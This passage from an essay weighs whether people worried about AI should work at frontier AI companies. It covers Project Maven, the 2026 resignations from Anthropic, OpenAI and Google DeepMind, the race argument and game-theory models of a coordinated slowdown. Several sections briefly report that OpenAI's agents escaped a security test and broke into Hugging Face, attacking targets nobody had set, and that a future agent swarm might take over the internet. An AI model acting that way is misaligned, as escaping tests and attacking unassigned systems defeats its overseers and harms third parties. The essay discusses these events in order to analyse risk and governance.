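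People still disagree about what the engineers were objecting to. SiliconANGLE's *After employee backlash, Google nixes renewal of Project Maven military AI project* (2018) described the contract as a way to improve the targeting of drone strikes. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business at the time, later called the protest a misunderstanding. By her account, reported in SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter*, Google's AI examined footage after the event for purposes such as detecting landmines, and the contract ruled out offensive targeting. Even if Greene is right about the contract, its terms did not determine how the work would later be used, since software that can pick out a vehicle in a video is also useful to somebody who wants to bomb it. Fortune (2018) relayed a senior defence official's description of Maven as a "pathfinder" that could bring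 Google more work at the Pentagon.

In April, Greene reportedly told a staff meeting that she was sorry Google had signed the contract before writing ethical guidelines, and promised that it would take on no similar work until it had some. On 1 June she announced that Google would not renew the contract, and six days later the company published a set of AI principles. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, wrote that Google would not support the use of AI in weapons but would keep working with the military in other ways. According to The Star's *Silicon Valley’s military turn* (2025), Google also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion military cloud contract, and other firms adopted similar principles.

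The Pentagon continued Maven. Palantir, a data company that had long wanted closer ties between technology firms and the military, replaced Google. SAN dates this to shortly after Google left, while Expansión's *Project Maven* (2026) dates it to 2024. Greene says the contractors who followed added the offensive targeting that Google's contract had excluded.

Google's rule against weapons work lasted less than seven years. In January 2024 its rival OpenAI loosened its own restrictions on military work. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, as Turner recalls in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In April 2026 it signed a classified contract with the Pentagon, reportedly worth $200 million. Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare* reports that more than 600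 employees wrote to Pichai to ask him to reject classified work, but he received their letter on the day Google signed. The contract reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful purpose, with exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance without human oversight, and gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

By then the US military was using Maven in a war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Expansión, Maven probably sped up the choice of targets, although neither the Pentagon nor Palantir, its main supplier, would discuss the system's performance. One strike on the first day hit a school and killed many children. The Pentagon opened an investigation, and the public evidence does not establish what part Maven played. Lawfare notes that Maven had reportedly also supported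 the capture of Venezuela's president. Expansión also reports that Google was among the companies competing to supply the AI model inside Maven, the programme it had left eight years earlier.

### What the withdrawal achieved

In 2018, a few engineers left Google in protest over its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Google then left the project. The protest achieved its immediate aim, and the company's pledge not to develop AI for weapons remained official policy for more than six years. Google's departure achieved much less, because the Pentagon found other suppliers.

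Google's withdrawal may still have slowed the programme, since the company had some of the best AI researchers in the world, but nobody has published a good estimate of the delay. It also led the Pentagon to hold a "listening tour", which built trust between the military and AI companies, according to testimony published by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. That trust is a gain for anyone who wants the military to use AI carefully, though it may also have made it easier for companies to return to military work, which the protesters had not asked for.

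The Pentagon also became more secretive about Maven. Lawfare reports that the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests since shortly after the 2018 controversy. If the publicity caused this, the protest, which began with a leak, made it harder for the public to learn about the later, more lethal version of the programme.

Greene thinks that Google should have stayed. "Refusing to engage doesn't change the outcome," she wrote, arguing that it only removes those who refuse from the decision. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave a similar reason for keeping military contracts when his own staff objected. Maven's growth after 2018 gives this argument some support. But it works only if Google would have kept its limits for years while the Pentagon pressed for more and rivals offered it. Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 while it was outside Maven, and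 a year later it accepted a contract that gave it no veto. A company that had worked on Maven throughout might have won more say over the rules, but it would also have had more revenue to lose by insisting on them.

It is harder to explain why the staff succeeded in 2018 and failed in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, writes that their leverage now appears limited. A dozen resignations can't account for the drop from more than 4,000 signatures to about 600, even if the most concerned employees had already left, as Hirschman's theory suggests. Fear probably explains more of the drop. According to Hendrix, Google fired 28 workers and then about 20 more after sit-ins in April 2024 over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The timing was also worse in 2026, because Google would have had to break a contract it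 had just signed, with several competitors ready to take the work, whereas in 2018 the protesters could ask managers not to renew one.

A larger protest does not guarantee more success. In autumn 2018, over 20,000 Google workers walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and Google met only some of their demands.

### Separating the effects of an exit

A resignation deprives the company of labour, sends a public signal, may free the person to speak, and ends their influence inside. Each of these effects could change the company, though not all in the same direction.

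The closest available measurement of the effect of losing staff is that of withdrawing capital, which has a tiny effect, and there are good reasons to expect the loss of scarce staff to matter more. But losing a dozen engineers could not by itself have forced a company of Google's size to drop a contract. Its managers were probably more worried about who might leave next. Greene wrote that Google had worked closely with its leading AI researchers on the new principles, which fits that explanation because those researchers would have been the hardest to replace. Since the petition and the resignations happened together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the decision.

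The public signal reached people outside Google. A reporter interviewed by KQED recalled employees at smaller companies taking note when Google's executives backed down. But those employees may have learned as much from the petition as from the resignations. Berk and van Binsbergen tested a similar signal, the public removal of a company from a fund's index, and found little effect on the share price. No comparable study shows how the public resignation of respected employees affects recruitment or a company's later decisions.

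People who leave an institution are not always free to speak. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project but had to keep his reason secret, and many companies ask departing staff to sign agreements that restrict what they can say. Some people who left AI companies in 2026 challenged such restrictions. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that one of them helped make Google reverse its position on gagging former staff. Cases like this show that a former employee can sometimes do what a current one could not, but they don't show how often this happens.

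The influence people lose by leaving is the hardest effect to measure, because nobody can observe what they would have achieved by staying. The 18% success rate for private engagement gives a rough idea of what large investors can do from inside. An individual employee who asks a company to abandon valuable work would probably succeed less often, at least without a group behind them.

People who stay can also overestimate their influence. Hirschman discussed officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, whose objections were expected and so could be discounted. By accepting that role, they gave up their strongest means of pressure, the threat to resign in protest.

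Hirschman saw that this trap is worst in organisations that can do great harm to everyone. A customer who gives up on a bad railway escapes its poor service, but an official who resigns over a war still has to live with the war. The more dangerous the organisation becomes, the easier it is for its members to believe that they must stay to prevent something worse, and they can keep believing this even when they no longer prevent anything. An employee who stays for this reason could tell managers in advance which decision would make them resign. This gives the employee's objection some force, but only if they are prepared to go, because managers will have little reason to believe a second threat if the first was empty.

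## How do people at AI companies justify joining, staying or leaving?

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, which gives it most of its basic abilities. In posts quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger stayed in his job, although he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities.

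The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* traces both staying at Anthropic and leaving it to one argument, that if worried people stop building AI, the least worried will take the lead. Coxon did not think this was a good enough reason to keep working there, but Hubinger apparently did.

### Joining a company that might do harm

Ten months earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had explained why he was joining the same company. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he studied how dangerous advanced AI might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's whole future in double digits, and says Anthropic could cause this or play an important part in it. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone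 alive. The best plan he knows for building superintelligence safely amounts to getting lucky or getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem first.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write the specification that describes how Claude should behave, though he was not sure the move was right. He also wanted to see how a company builds these systems, after years of writing about them from a distance. He raises the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their specification, and that a better specification won't make them obey. He gives this some weight, but answers that a system could also cause a disaster by following badly chosen instructions.

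Carlsmith tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. A company with the most capable models can study dangerous behaviour that outsiders cannot see, share the evidence and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but his footnotes weaken this comparison. It depends on what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and one argument that the company does harm is that it has drawn so many safety researchers into one place. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would cripple it commercially. This is a large concession, because dropping out of the race might matter most and would also hurt its business most.

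Carlsmith does not think his own choice depends on whether Anthropic does good overall. He accepts that people who join a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it already does. But a particular job can still reduce harm on balance. If each employee adds 1 unit of harm by making a company stronger, a safety researcher who also prevents 3 units reduces harm by 2, even though the company as a whole does harm.

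Carlsmith acknowledges that this calculation leaves open whether taking the job is permissible, and that people who reason alike may need to choose as if setting a policy for all of them. If hundreds of gifted people each decide that their own job is an exception, the company gains all of them. He does not try to settle either question. He relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knows, including Hubinger, are right to work at AI companies.

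The intuition that people one knows and admires are doing good is weak evidence that they are. Intuitions about individuals are more useful as counterexamples to the rule that nobody may ever work for a harmful institution, as William MacAskill used the case of Oskar Schindler.

One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, yet reaches the opposite conclusion. The reader also thought he had ignored an obvious alternative, working against the companies by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss ways to slow or halt the most advanced AI, which he calls capability restraint. He supports it, but argues that it mostly gives safety researchers more time, so somebody has to do the research. He adds that people inside companies can promote restraint too, for example by sharing evidence of danger.

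This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all safety work should happen outside the companies, but it does not show that Carlsmith, who already had a public audience, would achieve more inside one. He says much of his uncertainty is about what else he could have done, but he declines to give details, so readers can't check this part of his case. Another commenter defended him against the charge of rationalising, and thought he had weighed the objections and replies differently from his critic.

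### What the job may do to a person's judgement

Bilal Chughtai considered the same choice in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, which he wrote before joining a safety team at a frontier AI company, one of those that build the most capable models. He expected new employees to move towards the typical opinion of their colleagues, perhaps too slowly to notice. He thought the typical employee might be less afraid of future systems than he was, but added that they might be right, in which case moving towards their opinion would be an improvement.

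Carlsmith had the same worry. He thought it helped that he had published his main views on AI before joining, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with his colleagues. He refused to promise that he would never come to agree with his colleagues, because he had no strong reason to distrust what he might learn. This is reasonable, but if his judgement shifts, he will be using that same judgement to decide whether the shift was justified.

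Money can affect judgement as well. AI companies pay part of their staff's wages in shares, which employees receive only after a set time at the company. Chughtai warned that this could keep people at a company after they had decided to leave, and that owning shares could make risky decisions look better. He was more worried about senior people who decide when to release a model than about researchers far from those decisions. One commenter thought his emphasis was wrong, and argued that people join these companies mainly because they offer more money and status than other employers.

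A third objection is that employees can't speak freely. Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI, provided he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He recognises that informal pressure may still restrain him. He sent his essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and he agreed to keep them informally updated about his plans to write about AI. He says that finding he can't write as he wants to will be a strong reason to leave.

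Finally, a respected person who joins a company may lead others to trust it too much. Carlsmith tried to limit this by listing his disagreements with Anthropic. For example, he thought it was bad that the company used to have secret agreements forbidding former staff to criticise it. The list should help those who read it, but many more people will hear only that someone well known for worrying about AI has joined Anthropic. Chughtai warned that companies can use safety research for publicity even when it does little to make their products safer.

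### Should anyone who fears extinction take such a job?

Some people who share this view of the danger say no one should ever join a frontier AI company. They argue that these companies mainly produce more capable AI, which brings extinction closer until someone knows how to align it. They say joining a safety team does not avoid the problem, because companies use safety research to improve their products or to justify carrying on. They cite, for example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it made chatbots into products companies could sell.

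They also doubt that insiders can do much good in other ways. A junior employee who plans to raise the alarm may never see the most important secrets, will probably get only one chance, and may find that evidence that seems obvious to a researcher does not persuade a politician. An employee who hopes to slow the company down has to overcome its financial incentives and the pressure to keep up with its most reckless competitor. On this view, people with the skills to get such a job should work on policy or at an independent research organisation.

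Defenders of these jobs reply that alignment research is useless unless the companies building AI apply it, and that those companies need people who understand it to do so. They also argue that even a small improvement could save many lives. If a company has a 20% chance of building superintelligence safely, and everybody dies if it fails, a researcher who raises that chance to 20.01% saves an expected 800,000 of the eight billion people alive.

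But the same researcher may also bring superintelligence closer. Suppose each month of delay would add one percentage point to the chance of success, because people outside the company would use the time to solve more of the problem. Speeding the company up by about seven hours would then cancel the researcher's whole contribution. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the two sides need to settle how much the research helps and how much the lost time would have helped. People who think alignment will come from studying and training today's models tend to see the companies as the place to do it, while those who think it needs slower work of a different kind have more reason to care about the lost time.

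Jobs at the same company differ so much that it seems better to judge each one separately than to give one answer for all of them. Chughtai's essay refers readers to earlier discussion of some of these considerations by 80,000 Hours, the careers charity. A sensible rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up development of the most capable AI, such as training ever larger models, and to be more open to work on safety, policy or preventing theft of the models. People who follow this rule still need to ask how the company will use their results, and be willing to leave if they don't like the answer.

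Replaceability also differs between jobs. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that the companies are short of good engineers, so refusing an engineering job probably slows them a little. Chughtai wrote that far more people wanted to join the safety teams than those teams could hire. If so, one more applicant adds little to safety work. But a commenter on his essay argued that if a worried person refused the job, a less worried one would take it, and somebody who cared about safety would end up without paid work in the field because outside research was short of funding.

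The rule's weakness is that people apply it to themselves. Almost any work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, and an employee who enjoys the work has an incentive to call it safety research.

### The people who left in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February. Inshorts' *Anthropic's safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns, warns of 'world in peril'* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI and bioweapons. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reports his complaint that the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over a narrower issue, the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

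Several people left Google over its April contract with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). One was Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, where it stalled until Google signed. Managers had insisted that Google would not sign, and Turner had told them they were wrong. He says the contract did not restrict killer robots or mass surveillance, though press reports mention exceptions for both. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but he felt he could not stay in good conscience after Google signed.

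Coxon's reasons were more general. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and had switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were trapped in a race because they expected no one else to act responsibly.

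In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would have to if the race went on. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore mainly about what the companies were trying to build under such pressure, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular safety rule.

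Less than a week later, two researchers from DeepMind's safety team explained why they had left. One of them, Josh Engels, announced on 12 September that he had left three weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026), he had enjoyed his job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought nobody knew how to make AI safe enough to start a cycle of AI systems building better ones.

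The other was Chughtai, who had set out the case for and against such jobs before taking one. In a 14 September post quoted by Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*, he wrote that AI had the potential to kill everyone and that "we might be running out of time to avoid this outcome". He pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He was still optimistic that people could develop AI safely if the companies coordinated to end their race, and he planned to help more people work on reducing the risk.

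### How the public reacted

Coxon's warning spread much further than earlier ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that it drew more than 100 million views within days. Sharma's resignation post drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours, and a similar 2024 post by Jan Leike, a much more senior researcher at OpenAI, drew 6.1 million. Within about two days of Coxon's post, US senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

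Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. In February and March 2026, polls in the United States began to find majorities against the data centres that run AI, so by September many people were ready to believe the worst of the industry. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so the number of views does not show that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

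Colleagues who stayed also made a difference. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that the most senior employees tended to be the most worried. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". If Anthropic's safety researchers had all resigned, no current employee could have confirmed the account as they did. This fits Albert Hirschman's idea that exit works best when some people leave and others stay. But the public mood, the break-in at Hugging Face and these endorsements came at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered most.

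Critics complained that Coxon had given the public nothing to act on. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted internal messages, examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, or a proposal for a law. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected bad policy to follow. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck News, pointed out that Coxon had revealed no secret wrongdoing.

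Coxon's posts offered little evidence a regulator could use, and Sharma's letter offered even less. Turner's account is more useful as evidence because it describes a specific contract and what managers did before Google signed it. But it is hard to blame Coxon for not documenting misconduct when he said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners. He did propose something, if only in outline. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he called for more coordination between companies and suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary.

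Others were angry at those who had stayed. The writer Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger can at least answer one charge of complicity, because an employee who says publicly that the company has no plan is hardly reassuring outsiders on its behalf. But his honesty doesn't show whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

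Crediting Coxon with starting a wave of departures is too simple. Engels left DeepMind in August, before Coxon resigned, so Coxon can at most have influenced Engels's decision to talk about leaving. Chughtai's post echoed Coxon's words, but Chughtai had already resigned when he wrote it and did not say that Coxon had changed his mind.

### What stayers and leavers disagree about

Most of these people largely agree about how dangerous AI is. Marcus Williams, a current OpenAI employee who monitors AI agents, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal. Carlsmith joined Anthropic with an estimate in double digits.

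A simple model shows why the estimate alone can't tell people whether to stay. Let *P* be the probability of catastrophe, *s* the fraction by which a person's safety work lowers it, and *a* the fraction by which the person raises it, by speeding up the company or making it look trustworthy. Staying changes the probability of catastrophe by:

*P* × (*a* − *s*)

Whether *P* is 10% or 70%, staying reduces the risk if *s* is two in a million and *a* is one in a million, and increases it if those two figures are swapped. A higher *P* makes the decision more important but doesn't change which choice is better. People who agree on *P* can therefore reach opposite conclusions about staying, and *a* and *s* are both too small to measure.

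The type of work each person did explains some of their different choices. Coxon spent nearly all of his career making models more capable, so *a* was probably large for him and *s* small. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, and Marks wrote that he stays because he hopes his research will reduce the chance of extinction. All three could have accepted the rule against work that mainly speeds up AI and made the same choices. But the type of work can't explain everything, because Coxon resigned after moving to safety research, and Engels and Chughtai had worked on safety at DeepMind.

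Engels and Chughtai may also disagree about where safety work does the most good. Engels chose to test AI systems from outside, and Chughtai chose to bring more people into the field. In his earlier essay, Chughtai pointed out that if powerful AI arrives soon, research done outside a company has less time to reach the people who build its models, which seems to favour staying. Yet when he left, he thought time might be running out. He may have concluded that public pressure works faster than research, or that a slowdown had become more urgent than better methods. His earlier and later views are compatible, since he never thought a shortage of time was the only consideration.

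Leavers and stayers also both include people who want AI development to slow down. Marks wrote that many people at AI companies desperately want this, and he had signed an open letter on the subject that July. Coxon thought the break-in at Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which translates most of Coxon's posts into Croatian. Leavers and stayers disagree more about what to do until companies agree to slow down.

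Coxon seems to think that taking part is hard to justify in the meantime. He called the race an arrogant gamble that "shouldn't be launched from a private company's Slack", the messaging software its staff use. He urged other researchers not to treat "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep working without questioning it. Carlsmith agrees that no company should be allowed to run this risk, but he does not think this means that everyone worried about safety should refuse to work for one. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a company's wrongdoing also makes it wrong to work there, and partly about how far to trust its leaders.

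People at DeepMind also disagreed somewhat about the danger itself. Rohin Shah, who leads the safety team that Engels and Chughtai left, told Wiblin in an interview that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems would end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Someone who thinks *P* is fairly low can give more weight to what AI might do for medicine or the economy, and has less reason to treat every speedup as a disaster. Shah still chose to spend his career on safety, so he evidently thinks the risk is worth reducing.

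### Safeguards for people who join

Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to keep leaving possible. Employees can live on much less than their salary and save the rest, so that they do not need the job. They can keep friends outside the company. They can also commit publicly to conditions under which they would leave, and to milder ones under which they would reconsider. Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares lose their value.

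Another option is to set a time limit. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years to work at Anthropic for one year. Someone on a fixed term has to decide to stay on, rather than staying by default.

The evidence that such safeguards work is mostly anecdotal. Coxon left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, and said the money barely affected his decision. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, so leaving may have been easier for him than for someone with no other savings. Chughtai listed the pressures of the job before he took it, and knowing about them may have helped him leave later. But people who gradually lost their doubts and stayed are less likely to write about it, so a few public resignations can't show how often the safeguards fail.

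Exit conditions are probably more reliable if other people can check them. Carlsmith says he hopes to admit his mistake and leave if he concludes that joining Anthropic was wrong, but the job may alter the judgement he would use to decide that. His condition about writing is more reliable because his readers can see whether he is still publishing.

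## May a company build what it thinks dangerous because others will?

Many people join a frontier AI company because they fear what less careful companies would do without them, and some companies justify their existence the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, yet his company builds some of the most capable models in the world. He defended building them in two essays in the autumn of 2026, which also called on the whole industry to slow down.

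### The race argument

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if careful people refuse to build AI, they either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He expects the benefits to be very large, and thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong, so it is not a fixed probability. Amodei therefore thinks a careful company can make everyone's AI safer, because rivals will copy its methods and compete with its reputation. He calls this a race to the top. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's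 safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. Some of the other builders are less careful, or would use AI to support authoritarian rule.
3. A careful company near the front can make everyone's AI safer than it would otherwise be.
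4. So the company should build AI, carefully, even though it thinks AI is dangerous.

The first two steps resemble what the older chemist told George about his zealous rival. The third is a stronger claim, since George had no hope of making anyone else's laboratory safer.

The fear of authoritarian states gives democracies a reason to keep some company ahead, but it doesn't show that they need Anthropic to be that company. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's own estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, another American company would probably still be in the lead.

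### Objections to the race argument

A careful company may speed up the race that it hopes to make safer. Amodei says that a leading company can pull others towards good practices with more force, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefit is not worth the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic's progress pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even the best practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei also concedes that a company can exert some of this pull without being in the lead. His argument might therefore justify staying close behind the leaders, but a company needs some further reason to overtake them.

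Almost every rival can use the same argument, just as each of the five engineers could say that refusing would change nothing. If we ranked five companies by how careful they are, every company except the last could truthfully say that if it stopped, a less careful one would carry on. The argument would keep those four building, and the fifth, which in practice probably thinks it is careful too, would be unlikely to stop on its own.

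Under this reasoning, the people at risk have no say. A company that exposes billions of people to danger without their consent owes them some justification, and the claim that another company would expose them to more danger is at best a partial one. Patients whom AI might cure could benefit from the risk, but nobody asked them either. Amodei accepts that society must have a say, and thinks slower progress would leave more time for public debate.

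Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's interest in slowing its rivals does not make its proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to want somebody else to set the terms.

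### Two games

Game theory helps show what kind of agreement might work. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to hold back or race. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a company that holds back alone gets 0. The best choice then depends on what a company gets by racing while its rival holds back.

Suppose this is 3, perhaps because the winner makes money but ends up with a product it cannot fully control. If *h* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected values are:

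Hold back: 4*h* + 0(1 − *h*) = 4*h*

Race: 3*h* + 1(1 − *h*) = 2*h* + 1

A company does better by holding back when *h*, the probability that its rival will hold back, is above 0.5. If the company is 60% sure that its rival will hold back, its expected payoff is 2.4 from holding back and 2.2 from racing. If it is 40% sure, the payoffs are 1.6 from holding back and 1.8 from racing. Both companies would prefer to hold back if they could trust each other to do so.

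Verification helps in this game because it can raise *h*. Promises help less. A company that secretly plans to race gets 3 instead of 1 if its rival holds back, so it also has reason to promise restraint. An inspector who can see what the company is training gives the rival much better evidence.

Now suppose that racing alone pays 5, because the winner captures the whole market or gains a lasting military advantage. The expected value of racing becomes:

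5*h* + 1(1 − *h*) = 4*h* + 1

Racing is worth 1 more than holding back, whatever *h* is. Proof that the rival is holding back no longer helps, because the company would still prefer 5 to 4. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

To prevent this, somebody has to change the payoffs. If a regulator imposes a fine of more than 1 on every company that races, holding back is better at every value of *h*. A fine of 2 for breaking an agreement that the rival is keeping would cut the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3, which turns the second game into the first. The regulator would still need inspectors, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back gains 1 by racing, so a fine of 2 deters it only if the chance of detection is above 50%.

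Companies that expect to face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A company that breaks the agreement gets 5 once and 1 in each round after that, while one that keeps it gets 4 every time. If *k* is the probability that there will be another round, keeping the agreement is better when:

4/(1 − *k*) > 5 + *k*/(1 − *k*)

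This is true whenever *k* is above 0.25. The threat works if companies can see what their rivals have done, unless one breach could permanently decide the race.

Which game AI companies are in depends partly on what their leaders believe. A leader who thinks uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, will see little value in building it first. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which is closer to the second game. The payoffs also include only what the companies get, though other people may have far more to lose from a race. That is a reason for governments to pay for the inspectors and set the fines.

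### The unilateralist's curse

Honest mistakes can start a race even if nobody is greedy. Suppose five companies each consider whether a new model is safe enough to build. It is not, but each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it is and going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, and that member's judgement is especially likely to be wrong. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

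They recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the rest of the group thinks. If the five companies agreed to build only when at least three of them thought it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 6%. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 did something similar by waiting for a joint decision. (Both figures assume that the companies make their mistakes independently. In reality they read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so the chance that at least one is wrong is probably lower than 67%, and a vote would help less.)

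The curse partly supports the race argument. If one of the five companies drops out, the chance that another goes ahead is still 59%. But the curse also gives a company reason to doubt its judgement if it wants to go ahead when equally well-informed rivals have decided not to.

### Calls to slow down

By the middle of 2026, the leading companies were asking for a way to slow down together. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing dangerous work, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. A few days later, a post by two of OpenAI's leaders proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that this proposal fits poorly with the post's goal of building an automated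 AI researcher.

In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It stated that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names the day after the letter appeared.

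Mowshowitz stresses that the letter asked only for preparations, so people could sign it without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. That makes the signatures weaker evidence of support for a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would make the need for coordination common knowledge. This could help in the first game, where each company needs to know that the others also want to hold back. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

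Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

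He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, and he compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
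2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without adequate checks.
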